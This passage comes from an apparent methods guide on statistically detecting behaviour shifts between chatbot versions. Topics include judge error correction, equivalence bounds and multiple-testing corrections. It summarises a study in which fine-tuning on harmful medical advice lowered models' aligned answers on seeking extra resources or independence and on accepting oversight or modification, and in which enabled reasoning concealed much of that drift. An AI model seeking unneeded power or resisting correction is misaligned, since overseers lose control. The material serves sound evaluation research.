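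Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the only support was a nonsignificant result. Lakens recommends two one-sided tests instead, one to rule out a rise larger than the threshold and one to rule out an equally large fall. Researchers can do this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the thresholds, using 90% because each test has a 5% chance of error. For the repaired chatbot, the 90% interval is −3.2 to 5.2 points, so the data narrowly fail to rule out a 5-point rise. The fix may have worked completely, but confirming that would take more prompts.

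### Testing a model against itself

Kaplan's October 2026 study of "disposition drift" applies these methods to changes in how models behave. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on "self-interest", which test whether a model would turn down chances to gain more resources, access or independence than its task required. Another 30, on "oversight", test whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Another model paraphrased each question six ways, giving 180 prompts per topic. A third set contained 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A language model labeled every reply as aligned or not.

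To get models that had definitely changed, Kaplan trained copies of two models on 6,000 medical questions. Qwen3.5-9B has step-by-step reasoning that can be switched on or off, and Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning mode. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data from none to all. The baseline was the copy trained only on correct answers, because any extra training can change a model. Even training on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points. If the baseline had been the unmodified model, this drop would have looked like an effect of the bad advice.

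Before looking for changes, Kaplan ran a null test to measure how much the results moved when nothing had changed. Every model answered every prompt twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers. The true difference between them is zero by construction, even if the judge makes mistakes. Across 40 models and settings, the two self-interest rates typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 cases, which is what chance alone should produce. For the other two topics, the interval excluded zero in 1 and 0 of the 40 cases.

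A null test can measure noise and also expose errors in the method. In the September study, which compared ways of running models more cheaply, Kaplan included one technique that in theory leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. During development the technique still showed a difference, and Kaplan then found two faults in the experiment that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

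Kaplan also calculated the minimum detectable shift, which is 2.8 standard errors for 80% power. It ranged from 2.5 to 23.3 points across a selection of comparisons where little or nothing had changed. Three of them show the pattern:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful answers against none | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful answers against none | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
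| Llama: correct medical advice against the unmodified model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The same 30 questions gave a much more precise estimate for Qwen than for Llama, because answers vary less when a rate is near 0% or 100%. Qwen's baseline rate of aligned self-interest answers was about 95% with reasoning on and about 85% with it off, while Llama's was about 63%. With only 35 harmful requests, even a 10-point rise in compliance would probably have gone undetected, so a finding of "no change" on that set is weak evidence that compliance stayed the same.

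To learn how to improve precision, Kaplan divided the variability in six self-interest comparisons into three parts. The judge's inconsistency, measured by scoring the same replies twice, accounted for 2% to 16%. The models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96%, and real differences in the shift between questions accounted for up to 25%. Kaplan concludes that money is better spent on more questions than on a better judge. That seems right for random error, but scoring replies twice can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

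When Kaplan found no shift, Kaplan reported an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For Qwen with reasoning on, training on 75% harmful answers changed self-interest by −1.2 points, with a bound of 2.9 either way. For Llama, correct medical advice changed self-interest by −2.2 points, but the bound was 8.6, so a substantial change could have gone unnoticed. These bounds are somewhat less convincing than those in the September study, where Kaplan fixed the threshold before the run. In October, Kaplan calculated the bounds afterwards and compared them with a 5-point threshold that was set during planning but not formally committed to. The 2.9-point bound also leaves out differences between servers, which could be about as large.

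### A shift that a setting concealed

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until harmful answers made up 90% of it. Kaplan then switched reasoning off and put the same questions to the same trained models. The table shows the change in the aligned self-interest rate, in points, compared with training on correct advice only:

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
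|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, a model that had looked unchanged to within about 3 points was actually 30 points less aligned. Its medical advice followed the same pattern. On questions outside the training data, it gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily as the share of harmful training rose.

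Even a little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate run at 75%, self-interest dropped by 21 points when the model answered without reasoning, and by 5 points when it first reasoned for at most 256 tokens (pieces of words). That limit usually cut the reasoning off before the model had finished. One of several possible explanations Kaplan offers is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly.

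The equivalence bound at 75% therefore applied only to the model with reasoning on. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and a safety test at the default setting wouldn't cover those products. A flaw report should state whether reasoning was on and how much the researcher allowed, along with the temperature, the model version, any system prompt, and the means of access. It should also list any settings the researcher couldn't see or control. Without these details, a developer may try to reproduce a 10-point shift with different settings, find nothing, and close the report.

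The treatment of unfinished answers can affect whether a shift is detected. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that used up their 8,000 tokens before reaching an answer and asked the question again. The copy trained on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the prompts. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drop of about 4 points became detectable at 75%. The discarded replies may have contained more of the changed behavior than the ones Kaplan kept.

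Kaplan tested only two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and caused the changes deliberately. Most levels of harmful training had a single training run. The study didn't include a commercial chatbot or an ordinary update by a developer, or test whether a model could hide a change on purpose. Larger models may well behave differently with reasoning on and off, and their answers may vary more or less between runs. A researcher who studies a commercial chatbot therefore shouldn't assume the same 3-point precision, but can use the same null test. In the 200-prompt example, that means giving the old version the prompts a second time, which requires 200 more outputs.

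## How much error does the scoring of outputs add?

The 200-prompt comparison counted 40 agreements from the old version and 60 from the new one, assuming every label was correct. A person or a language model acting as a judge assigns those labels, and both make mistakes. If the mistakes are equally common for both versions, they make a real shift look smaller. If they are more common for one version, they can create an apparent shift when the behavior hasn't changed.

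### Deciding what counts as agreement

Suppose a user says Napoleon was unusually short and asks how this affected his career. A chatbot could repeat the claim, correct it, say that many people believe it, or discuss his career without mentioning his height. The first answer agrees with the user and the second doesn't, but two careful people could disagree about how to label the other two. A written definition should settle such cases before the labeling starts, preferably with borderline examples. If the flaw report includes the definition, the developer can label the same outputs the same way.

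Human labelers should work separately, without knowing which version wrote an output, and have a rule for settling disagreements, because they won't agree on everything. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used a collection of attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites. Two experts had each labeled 84 of the attempts as successes or failures, and they agreed on 89%.

A model judge reads the definition, the prompt and the output, and returns a label. It is practical to run on thousands of outputs, but a loose definition can make it measure the wrong thing. In one of Li's tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled customer requests for a shop. A check of the shop's final database showed that GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude's. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 18 points ahead, with a confidence interval far from zero.

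Li had asked the judge whether the agent followed the shop's policy, which forbids agents to use a software tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o did so much less often, but the database check doesn't test for it. The judge cited the rule in about a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations, and never for GPT-4o's. Either standard might be reasonable, but a researcher who relied on the judge to learn which agent got the orders right would have picked the wrong agent.

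### Equal errors shrink a shift

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of outputs with the behavior that the judge labels as having it. *Specificity* is the share of outputs without the behavior that the judge labels as not having it. The judge's observed rate combines the real cases it catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

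Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for model judges and traces it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening tests.

Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the old chatbot really agrees with 100 of 800 false claims, or 12.5%. The judge correctly flags 90 of those agreements and wrongly flags 70 of the 700 other answers, so the measured rate is 160 of 800, or 20%. The new version really agrees with 200 of the 800, or 25%. The judge correctly flags 180 of those and wrongly flags 60 of the other 600, so the measured rate is 240 of 800, or 30%.

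The measured rise is therefore 10 points when the real rise is 12.5, and the measured ratio is 1.5 when agreement has doubled. When the judge's error rates are the same for both sets of outputs, the measured shift equals the real shift multiplied by the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's index. The index is 0.8 here, compared with 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random.

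False alarms matter most when the behavior is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, applied the correction to a judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction changed an observed rate of about 20% by less than a percentage point, but it changed rates of 5% to 8% by more. At those error rates, an observed 6% becomes 3.3%, because about half of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. The study reports the raw and corrected rates side by side, and a flaw report should do the same.

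### Unequal errors invent a shift

Now suppose the update changed how the chatbot writes but left its agreement rate at 12.5%. It used to correct users bluntly, and now it first says it can see why someone would believe the claim. The judge mistakes some of these polite corrections for agreement, so its specificity falls from 90% to 80%. It still flags 90 of the 100 real agreements, but it now wrongly flags 140 of the 700 other answers. The observed rate is 230 out of 800, or about 29%, compared with 20% for the old version.

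None of the methods for comparing versions would catch this. With 800 outputs from each version, the p-value would be below 0.0001, and a larger study would only make the false result look more certain. A null test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it compares two sets of answers from the same version, which have the same style.

Correcting both rates with the old version's specificity lowers the new version's rate from 28.75% to 23.4% but increases the false shift from 8.75 points to 10.9. The correction divides any difference between the measured rates by Youden's index, whether the difference comes from scoring errors or a real shift.

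Li tested whether model judges make more errors on some AI coding agents than on others, using 35 agents that had each tried to fix the same 250 software problems. Three judges read every proposed fix and predicted whether it worked, and Li compared their predictions with the results of the projects' tests. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed fixes, depending on the agent. All three judges were more likely to accept failed fixes from agents that succeeded more often, even when the fixes were for the same problems, perhaps because a capable agent's mistakes look more convincing.

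Li then used the three judges to compare 20 pairs of successive versions or configurations. In 32 of the 60 resulting comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two. In one case, a change of settings left an agent's success rate almost the same (−0.4 points), but two judges' scores showed significant gains of 8 and 9.6 points. The average error was smaller, at 3.8 points. When Li used the judge's error rates on the old version to correct the new version's rate, the average error rose to 19.5 points, and the correction made the result worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons.

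Predicting whether code works without running it is hard, and the judges' Youden indexes were typically only 0.19 to 0.38. It should be easier to tell whether a chatbot agreed that Napoleon was short, so the distortion would probably be smaller. The tests that Li used as the reference can also be wrong. Another model, which was given the correct fix, disputed 23% of the test failures that most of the judges had accepted.

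*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even clearer reversal on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw labels from two judges put Gemma 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 22 and 33 points. With separate error rates for each model, the estimates no longer confidently favored the wrong model, but one judge's interval ran from −64 to +53 points because that judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor or its quality differs between models.

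### A different judge, a different rate

Even if a judge treats both versions alike, another judge might give a different rate. Messing measured this with 141 answers from four chatbots to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three model judges labeled the answers safe or unsafe under five wordings of their instructions. Most answers were plainly safe, so nearly all the disagreement was about a few borderline ones.

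| Source of variation | Share of the variance in the average safety rate |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Answers differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve judges add up to 73%, and the total stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out. Rewording the instructions barely changed the average across judges, but it changed individual judges' scores. So a researcher who finds a stable rate across several wordings with one judge can't assume that another judge would be equally stable.

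Ordinary standard errors leave out the variation that comes from the choice of judge and wording. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, they were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included it. More data doesn't solve the problem. Messing also had judges compare pairs of chatbot answers, and took the average over three judges and five wordings as the target. With 2,000 pairs, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained that target only 78% of the time. This was less often than with 100 pairs, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the result from that one judge and wording.

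These figures probably overstate the problem for a study that measures a shift between two versions. If one judge is stricter than another but treats both versions alike, much of the effect of its strictness cancels when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other, though its disagreements with the other judge about particular answers may not. Kaplan's finding that the judge added little noise doesn't conflict with Messing's, because Kaplan compared one judge only with itself.

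Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error for the safety benchmark by 49%, but would require nine times as many calls to the judges. This reduction only reflects how consistent the judges are. If all three mistake politeness for agreement, their average will be consistent but wrong, and only a comparison with trusted labels can reveal the error.

### Blind hand labels from both versions

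To find out how a judge errs, the researcher draws outputs at random from both versions, removes anything that identifies the version, shuffles them, and labels them by hand before looking at the judge's labels. Checking only the outputs that the judge flagged would leave out the agreements it missed. If the researcher adjusts the judge's instructions after seeing its mistakes, measuring its accuracy requires a fresh set of hand-labeled outputs.

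A small check can easily miss a difference in the judge's error rates between versions. A researcher needs about 200 outputs without the behavior from each version to have 80% power to distinguish a specificity of 90% from one of 80%. With 30 hand labels per version, the chance of detecting that difference is about one in six. Correcting each version's results with its own hand labels is safer than assuming the judge's errors are equal because a small check found no significant difference.

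*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a stated limit, accounting for the uncertainty from a small hand-labeled set. The researcher uses the hand labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), converts the limit into the rate the judge would report, and then tightens the converted limit to allow for errors in the estimates.

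In the simulation, the limit is 25%, with 100 hand-labeled outputs and 10,000 outputs labeled by the judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a true rate of 25% corresponds to an observed rate of 30%. If those error rates were known exactly, the model would pass with an observed rate below about 29.2%. Because they are estimated from only 100 hand labels, the threshold falls to about 25%. To show that a model *exceeds* the limit, an outside researcher would need an observed rate above about 35%. Almost all of the margin between 30% and 35% comes from having only 100 hand labels, so another 10,000 judged outputs would hardly change it.

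Feng and colleagues also tested the method on two collections of online comments, which small models had classified as toxic or not, and on a chatbot's answers to prompts about safety. The method kept the rate of wrongly approved models at about the intended 5%. It approved more of the models that deserved to pass than a test based on the hand labels alone when the judge was accurate, but could approve fewer when the judge was poor. The paper describes the 5% limit as guaranteed in finite samples, but the theorem includes an error term that shrinks only as the number of labels grows, so the limit is approximate for small samples. Feng and colleagues say the method may be imprecise when failures are rare.

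### How many hand labels does a shift need?

For a corrected rate r, Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from the judged outputs with the uncertainty from the hand labels:

SE(corrected) = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + r² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ) / (se + sp − 1)

Here p is the observed rate in n judged outputs, and se and sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In a separate set of hand-labeled outputs, m₁ show the behavior and m₀ don't. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add an extra success and failure to the counts. In their simulation of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

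The hand labels add a lot of uncertainty because each error rate depends on only some of them. If the chatbot really agrees 25% of the time, 30 hand labels will include about eight agreements. A judge that identifies seven of the eight has a measured sensitivity of 88%, but the Wilson interval runs from 53% to 98%.

Sometimes the researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and calculating the rate from the hand labels alone. According to a formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity makes the estimate more precise only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited judged outputs. They tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on the hand labels at any true rate.

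Arawjo's software package, evalstats, uses another method, *prediction-powered inference*. It starts with the rate in the hand-labeled outputs and adjusts it depending on whether the judge found more or less of the behavior in the full set than in that sample. Suppose that 25 of 100 hand-labeled outputs show agreement, while the judge flags 31 of those 100 and 30% of all 1,000 outputs. The sample seems to contain slightly too much agreement, so the estimate falls from 25% to 24%. If the judge's labels are only loosely correlated with the hand labels, the adjustment is smaller.

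The table below shows approximate 95% intervals for the real 12.5-point rise in the first worked case. Each version answers its own set of unrelated prompts, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| Labels for each version | Interval for the shift (points) |
|---|---|
| 200 judged, with 30 other outputs hand-labeled for the correction | −9 to 34 |
| 200 judged, with 100 other outputs hand-labeled for the correction | −2 to 27 |
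| 200 judged, with the judge's error rates known exactly | 2 to 23 |
| 200 hand-labeled, with no judge | 5 to 20 |
| 1,000 judged, 100 of them also hand-labeled, combined by prediction-powered inference | 5 to 20 |

So if a study has only 200 outputs from each version, the researcher should label all of them by hand and leave the judge out. A judge becomes useful when there are many more outputs than anyone can read. In the last row, it halves the number of hand labels needed for the same precision.

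That saving depends on a good judge. In Li's coding comparisons, hand-checking 80 problems would give an interval 14.9 points wide, and adding the judges' labels would narrow it only to 14.2. Arawjo suggests squaring the correlation between the judge's labels and the hand labels. At 0.4, each hand label is worth about one and a half, and below 0.2 the judge isn't worth using. For the judge in the table, the squared correlation is 0.44 for the old version and 0.57 for the new one.

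Arawjo recommends hand-labeling at least 30 randomly chosen outputs per version, and sets evalstats to report nothing with fewer than 15 and to require at least 50 judged outputs. These minimums come partly from simulations of more than 2,000 situations with no real difference between versions, which varied the judge's bias, its random errors and the number of hand labels. The corrected tests kept their false-alarm rate near 5%. Thirty labels are therefore enough for the method to work as intended, but may be too few to detect a shift. If the judge labeled 300 outputs from each version and the researcher labeled 30 of them, the interval for the same 12.5-point rise would be about −2 to 27, which includes zero.

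The correction is still necessary when the agreement score is high. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and treat anything above about 0.6 as "substantial". In one of Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no labels, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings in about 37% of tests.

Arawjo found the same problem in real data, using 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average of six model judges had a kappa of 0.66 with human scores, but the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). After correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random selections of essays, and only 5% gave a significant result.

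A biased judge can also hide a real change. In a simulated example, Arawjo gave a judge a preference for long answers and had it score 60 pairs of texts, each text out of 25. The new version was actually better by 1.5 points, but its texts were shorter, and the judge scored it 0.08 points lower than the old one. Correcting the scores with 15 hand labels per version gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points. Over 60 repetitions, the correction changed the verdict about 63% of the time, so 15 labels often helped but couldn't be relied on.

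These corrections all assume the hand labels are correct. If labelers disagree about whether "many people believe that" counts as agreement, the researcher can report how often the model agrees under both a strict and a loose definition. If that rate rises by a similar amount under both, the developer can't easily attribute the shift to the researcher's choice of definition.

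## What if many behaviors were tried before one was reported?

In the 200-prompt comparison, the rise in agreement had a p-value of 0.0012. Suppose the researcher also tested the chatbot for flattery, invented references, needless refusals and 36 other behaviors, and reported only the one with the smallest p-value. If the update changed none of the 40 behaviors and the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would be 0.0012 or lower in nearly 5% of such searches. At least one behavior would have a p-value below 0.05 in 87% of them.

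The number of tests grows quickly because the choices multiply. Ten behaviors, two chatbots and two ways of wording the prompts make 40 tests, and a second scoring rule makes 80. To see how much such choices matter, Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to shift toward an irrelevant number. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Someone could pick three models from different companies whose results happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

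Comparing several models also makes false positives more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairs of models showed a statistically significant difference in 19% of the simulations. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but these tests were not independent because each model appeared in three pairs.

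### Three corrections on one list

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. A p-value of 0.0012 becomes 0.048 if it was the smallest of 40, which is still below 0.05, but it becomes 0.06 if it was the smallest of 50. The correction keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests are related. It lowered the error rate in Mandujano Reyes's simulation to 4%. On real results from six models, 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction and 3 did after.

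Two other methods use the whole list of p-values. Suppose the researcher tested eight behaviors and sorted the results:

| Behavior | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with false claims | 0.0012 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Praises weak essays | 0.0068 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| Refuses harmless medical questions | 0.011 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| Invents references | 0.027 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
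| Gives legal advice without a warning | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Drops a right answer when the user objects | 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| Replies in the wrong language | 0.22 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| Reveals its system prompt | 0.64 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Six of the eight are below 0.05. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.05/8, or 0.0063, and only the first meets it.

*Holm's method* checks the p-values from smallest to largest and loosens the limit at each step. The smallest has to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. Here 0.0012 and 0.0068 pass, but the third, 0.011, is above 0.05/6 (about 0.0083), so the researcher declares two findings. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never produces fewer findings.

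The *Benjamini–Hochberg method*, published in 1995, starts with the largest p-value and works toward the smallest. The limit for each p-value is its rank times 0.05/8. The last three p-values are above their limits, but the fifth, 0.030, is below its limit of 0.0313. The researcher therefore declares findings for that behavior and the four with smaller p-values. These include the invented references, even though their p-value of 0.027 is slightly above its own limit.

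Benjamini–Hochberg yields more findings because its guarantee is weaker. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared findings that are false. At a 5% setting, about one declared finding in 20 may be false on average, and this holds only if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

Holm is better for a report that accuses a developer of one or two specific changes, since each accusation should hold up on its own. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad audit that gives the developer a list of probable shifts to follow up. The researcher can't claim that a given item on that list has only a 5% chance of being false, because the weaker items are more likely to be mistakes. Bonferroni is useful when a developer knows only the best p-value and the number of tests.

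Software often prints adjusted p-values instead of limits, and Holm's method can give several results the same value. The fourth, fifth and sixth behaviors in the table all have an adjusted value of 0.135, because an adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it. In *evalci*'s comparison of nine models, three different pairs got 0.065 for this reason. These values are best read as pass or fail.

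### Which tests belong to the same family?

Researchers correct for a *family* of tests, not for every test they have ever run. If they can define the family freely, they can make almost any result pass.

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for signs of reasoning that models don't write down, has a good rule: "Families group tests by their claims, not by convenience." The paper puts the 16 tests behind its main claims into one family. Seven were significant before Holm correction and six after.

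Researchers can disagree about which tests the rule groups together. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested whether cues in a prompt change how often models refuse. It ran 24 tests on harmful requests and 24 on harmless ones, and corrected each set separately. That is reasonable if "refuses fewer harmful requests" and "refuses more harmless ones" are separate claims. If a report claimed only that cues affect refusals, and relied on whichever set gave a result, all 48 tests would belong together and the first Holm limit would halve, from 0.0021 to 0.0010.

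Unreported tests still count toward the correction for multiple comparisons. The *evalci* analysis highlighted only the eight pairs of adjacent models in its ranking of nine, but it corrected for all 36 possible pairs because it had compared them all.

For a flaw report, a sensible family of tests is every one whose result could have become the report's main claim. That includes the behaviors the researcher dropped, the other chatbots they would have reported on, and any scoring rules they tried and abandoned. It doesn't include a null test, which only measures noise. A researcher who is especially worried about one behavior can name it as the main question before collecting data, test it at the full 5% level, and treat the rest as a separate family. They can't do this after seeing which p-value was smallest.

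### Searches that nobody can count

Most searches start informally, without a list of tests. For example, a researcher might chat with a new version of a chatbot for a week, feel that it has become more flattering, reword some questions until the effect is clear, and then run one formal test. Counting this as a single test would be misleading, because the researcher would have tested something else if the chatbot had seemed colder or lazier, but no other count is clearly right.

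If the developer knows roughly how large the search was, it can divide 0.05 by the reported p-value to find how many tests there could have been with the result still significant after a Bonferroni correction. The limit is 41 tests for a p-value of 0.0012 and 50,000 for a p-value of one in a million. Someone who spent a week rewording prompts could easily have made 41 choices but probably not 50,000.

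It's usually simpler to start again with fresh prompts. The researcher first writes down the behavior, the expected direction, the two versions, the settings, the scoring rule and the number of prompts. Then they write the new prompts, run the test once and report the result whatever it is. The p-value from this test needs no correction for the earlier search, because the new data weren't used in that search. Rerunning the old prompts doesn't solve the problem, since the researcher may have kept them because they worked. Paraphrases of them have much the same problem.

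*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of language models' descriptions of their own behavior, put each claim in writing, including its direction and rough size, before scoring any of the held-out data. It scored those data only once. Nine of the 13 predictions held exactly as specified. The other four would probably have looked just as convincing if the study had stopped at the development data.

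Researchers can also build the split into the search. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) divides the prompts on each topic into two sets. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and proposes a difference between the original model and the changed one. Another model, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, scores answers from the second set by how well they fit the proposed difference. The Benjamini–Hochberg method then determines which differences to keep.

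In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with a copy retrained on another model's reasoning, about 108 of 135 proposed differences passed. For a model with only some facts edited, about 41 of 135 passed. Some of the differences that passed were slight. For the weakest ones, the score put a random pair of answers, one from each model, in the predicted order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

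### A pilot result that shrank

A fresh test also corrects the size of the shift. Before the main study of "disposition drift", Kaplan ran a pilot on a model trained on harmful medical advice, using 47 questions about seven kinds of behavior. The overall score hardly changed (−2.6 points, with an interval that included zero). But the rate of aligned answers fell by about 18 points for self-interest (with an interval from roughly 7 to 30) and by about 16 points for accepting oversight, a borderline result.

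Kaplan chose those two behaviors for the main study because their scores had changed in the pilot, so the main study used new questions for both. On the new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points (8 to 17), about two-thirds of the drop in the pilot. Acceptance of oversight fell from 88.5% to 85.8%, a small fraction of its pilot drop, and Kaplan treats that result as only suggestive.

Some shrinkage is normal because each pilot estimate is the true shift plus some luck, and the largest estimates tend to be those with favorable luck. Reporting only significant results inflates estimates in the same way. If an update really raised agreement by 5 points, the 200-prompt study would reach significance about 41% of the time, and the average estimate in those cases would be nearly 8 points. The new questions could also have been less sensitive than the old ones, so luck may not explain all of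 Kaplan's drop.

This affects how large the second study should be. A researcher who plans for an effect of 18 points when the true effect is 12 will write fewer than half the prompts needed.

### Agents that search for behaviors

AI agents can now run the whole search, which makes the problem worse because they can propose and test new behaviors so cheaply. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often such agents are wrong. The agents had 400 to 900 queries to look for patterns in another model, in five tasks:

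- For which dishes does it write longer recipes in French than in English?
- On which topics does it answer without hedging words such as "perhaps"?
- When does it draw cats of a certain color more often than expected?
- When does it draw mostly right-handed people?
- Which half-finished patterns can it complete symmetrically?

They first tried five search methods that use no statistical tests. These ranged from asking the target model to describe itself to having an agent keep a research log and use it to choose new prompts. The researchers then checked each claimed pattern with 100 fresh queries. Depending on the method, an estimated 27% to 93% of the findings were false on the text tasks, and 51% to 67% on the image tasks. In one case, the agent with the research log claimed that an image model completed Chinese characters correctly less than 90% of the time, but the model got 95 of 100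 right on fresh queries.

The first fix used half the queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them, then applied a correction related to Benjamini–Hochberg. This brought the false discovery rate close to the intended 10% overall, but it lost 36% of the true discoveries.

Their own method, DISCO, spreads the testing over several rounds:

1. The agent picks a pattern, either a new one or one it has tested before. In the strict version, it sees only whether the evidence so far is weak, moderate or strong, and never the target's answers.
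2. If the pattern is new, the agent chooses a statistical test and a baseline, and can't change them later.
3. A separate call to the agent's model writes 20 to 50 fresh prompts, the target answers them, and the test gives a p-value.
4. The software converts the p-value into an *e-value* and multiplies it by the pattern's earlier e-values.
5. The pattern leaves the search when this running total reaches 50, when it falls below 0.99, or after three rounds.

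An e-value works like the winnings from a $1 bet against the claim that there is no pattern. If there is none, the bettor ends up with at most $1 on average. One formula for converting a p-value p into an e-value is κp^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ at one-half, a p-value of 0.01 becomes $5 and a p-value of 0.5 becomes about 70 cents. Staking the $5 on a second round that also gives a p-value of 0.01 turns it into $25.

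When the queries run out, the software ranks the totals from largest to smallest. To declare the top k of K patterns at a false discovery rate of 10%, the kth total has to be at least 10K/k. With 20 patterns, a single finding would need a total of 200, but five findings would need only 40 each. (The experiments used a refinement that makes this somewhat less demanding.)

Earlier versions of this rule required K to be fixed in advance. With 900 queries in batches of 30, K would have to be 30, the most patterns the agent could test. DISCO instead uses the number the agent actually tested. If that is 12, every limit falls by 60%. This is fair only because the first step keeps the agent from seeing the answers. An agent that saw them could let lucky results influence how many patterns it tested. A looser version shows the agent the evidence but gives a weaker guarantee, and the published results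 average the two versions.

DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was between 0% and 2% on every task. DISCO averaged about seven true discoveries per search, compared with about four for the closest method that fixes K in advance. One confirmed pattern is that an image model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an angry one. On the symmetry task, however, DISCO averaged about one true discovery, fewer than any of the five methods without tests.

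The guarantee assumes that the p-values are valid and that the target doesn't change during the search or retain earlier queries. An update to a commercial chatbot partway through would violate that assumption. The same agent also wrote and graded the fresh queries used to check the findings, so a consistent grading mistake could go undetected in both the search and the check.

### Choosing the next test from the last result

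A human researcher is unlikely to agree to ignore the chatbot's answers when deciding what to try next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the auditor use every earlier result, but it addresses a narrower question. The auditor fixes a threshold and a minimum group size, such as 5% of all cases, and tests whether the system falls below the threshold in any group at least that large.

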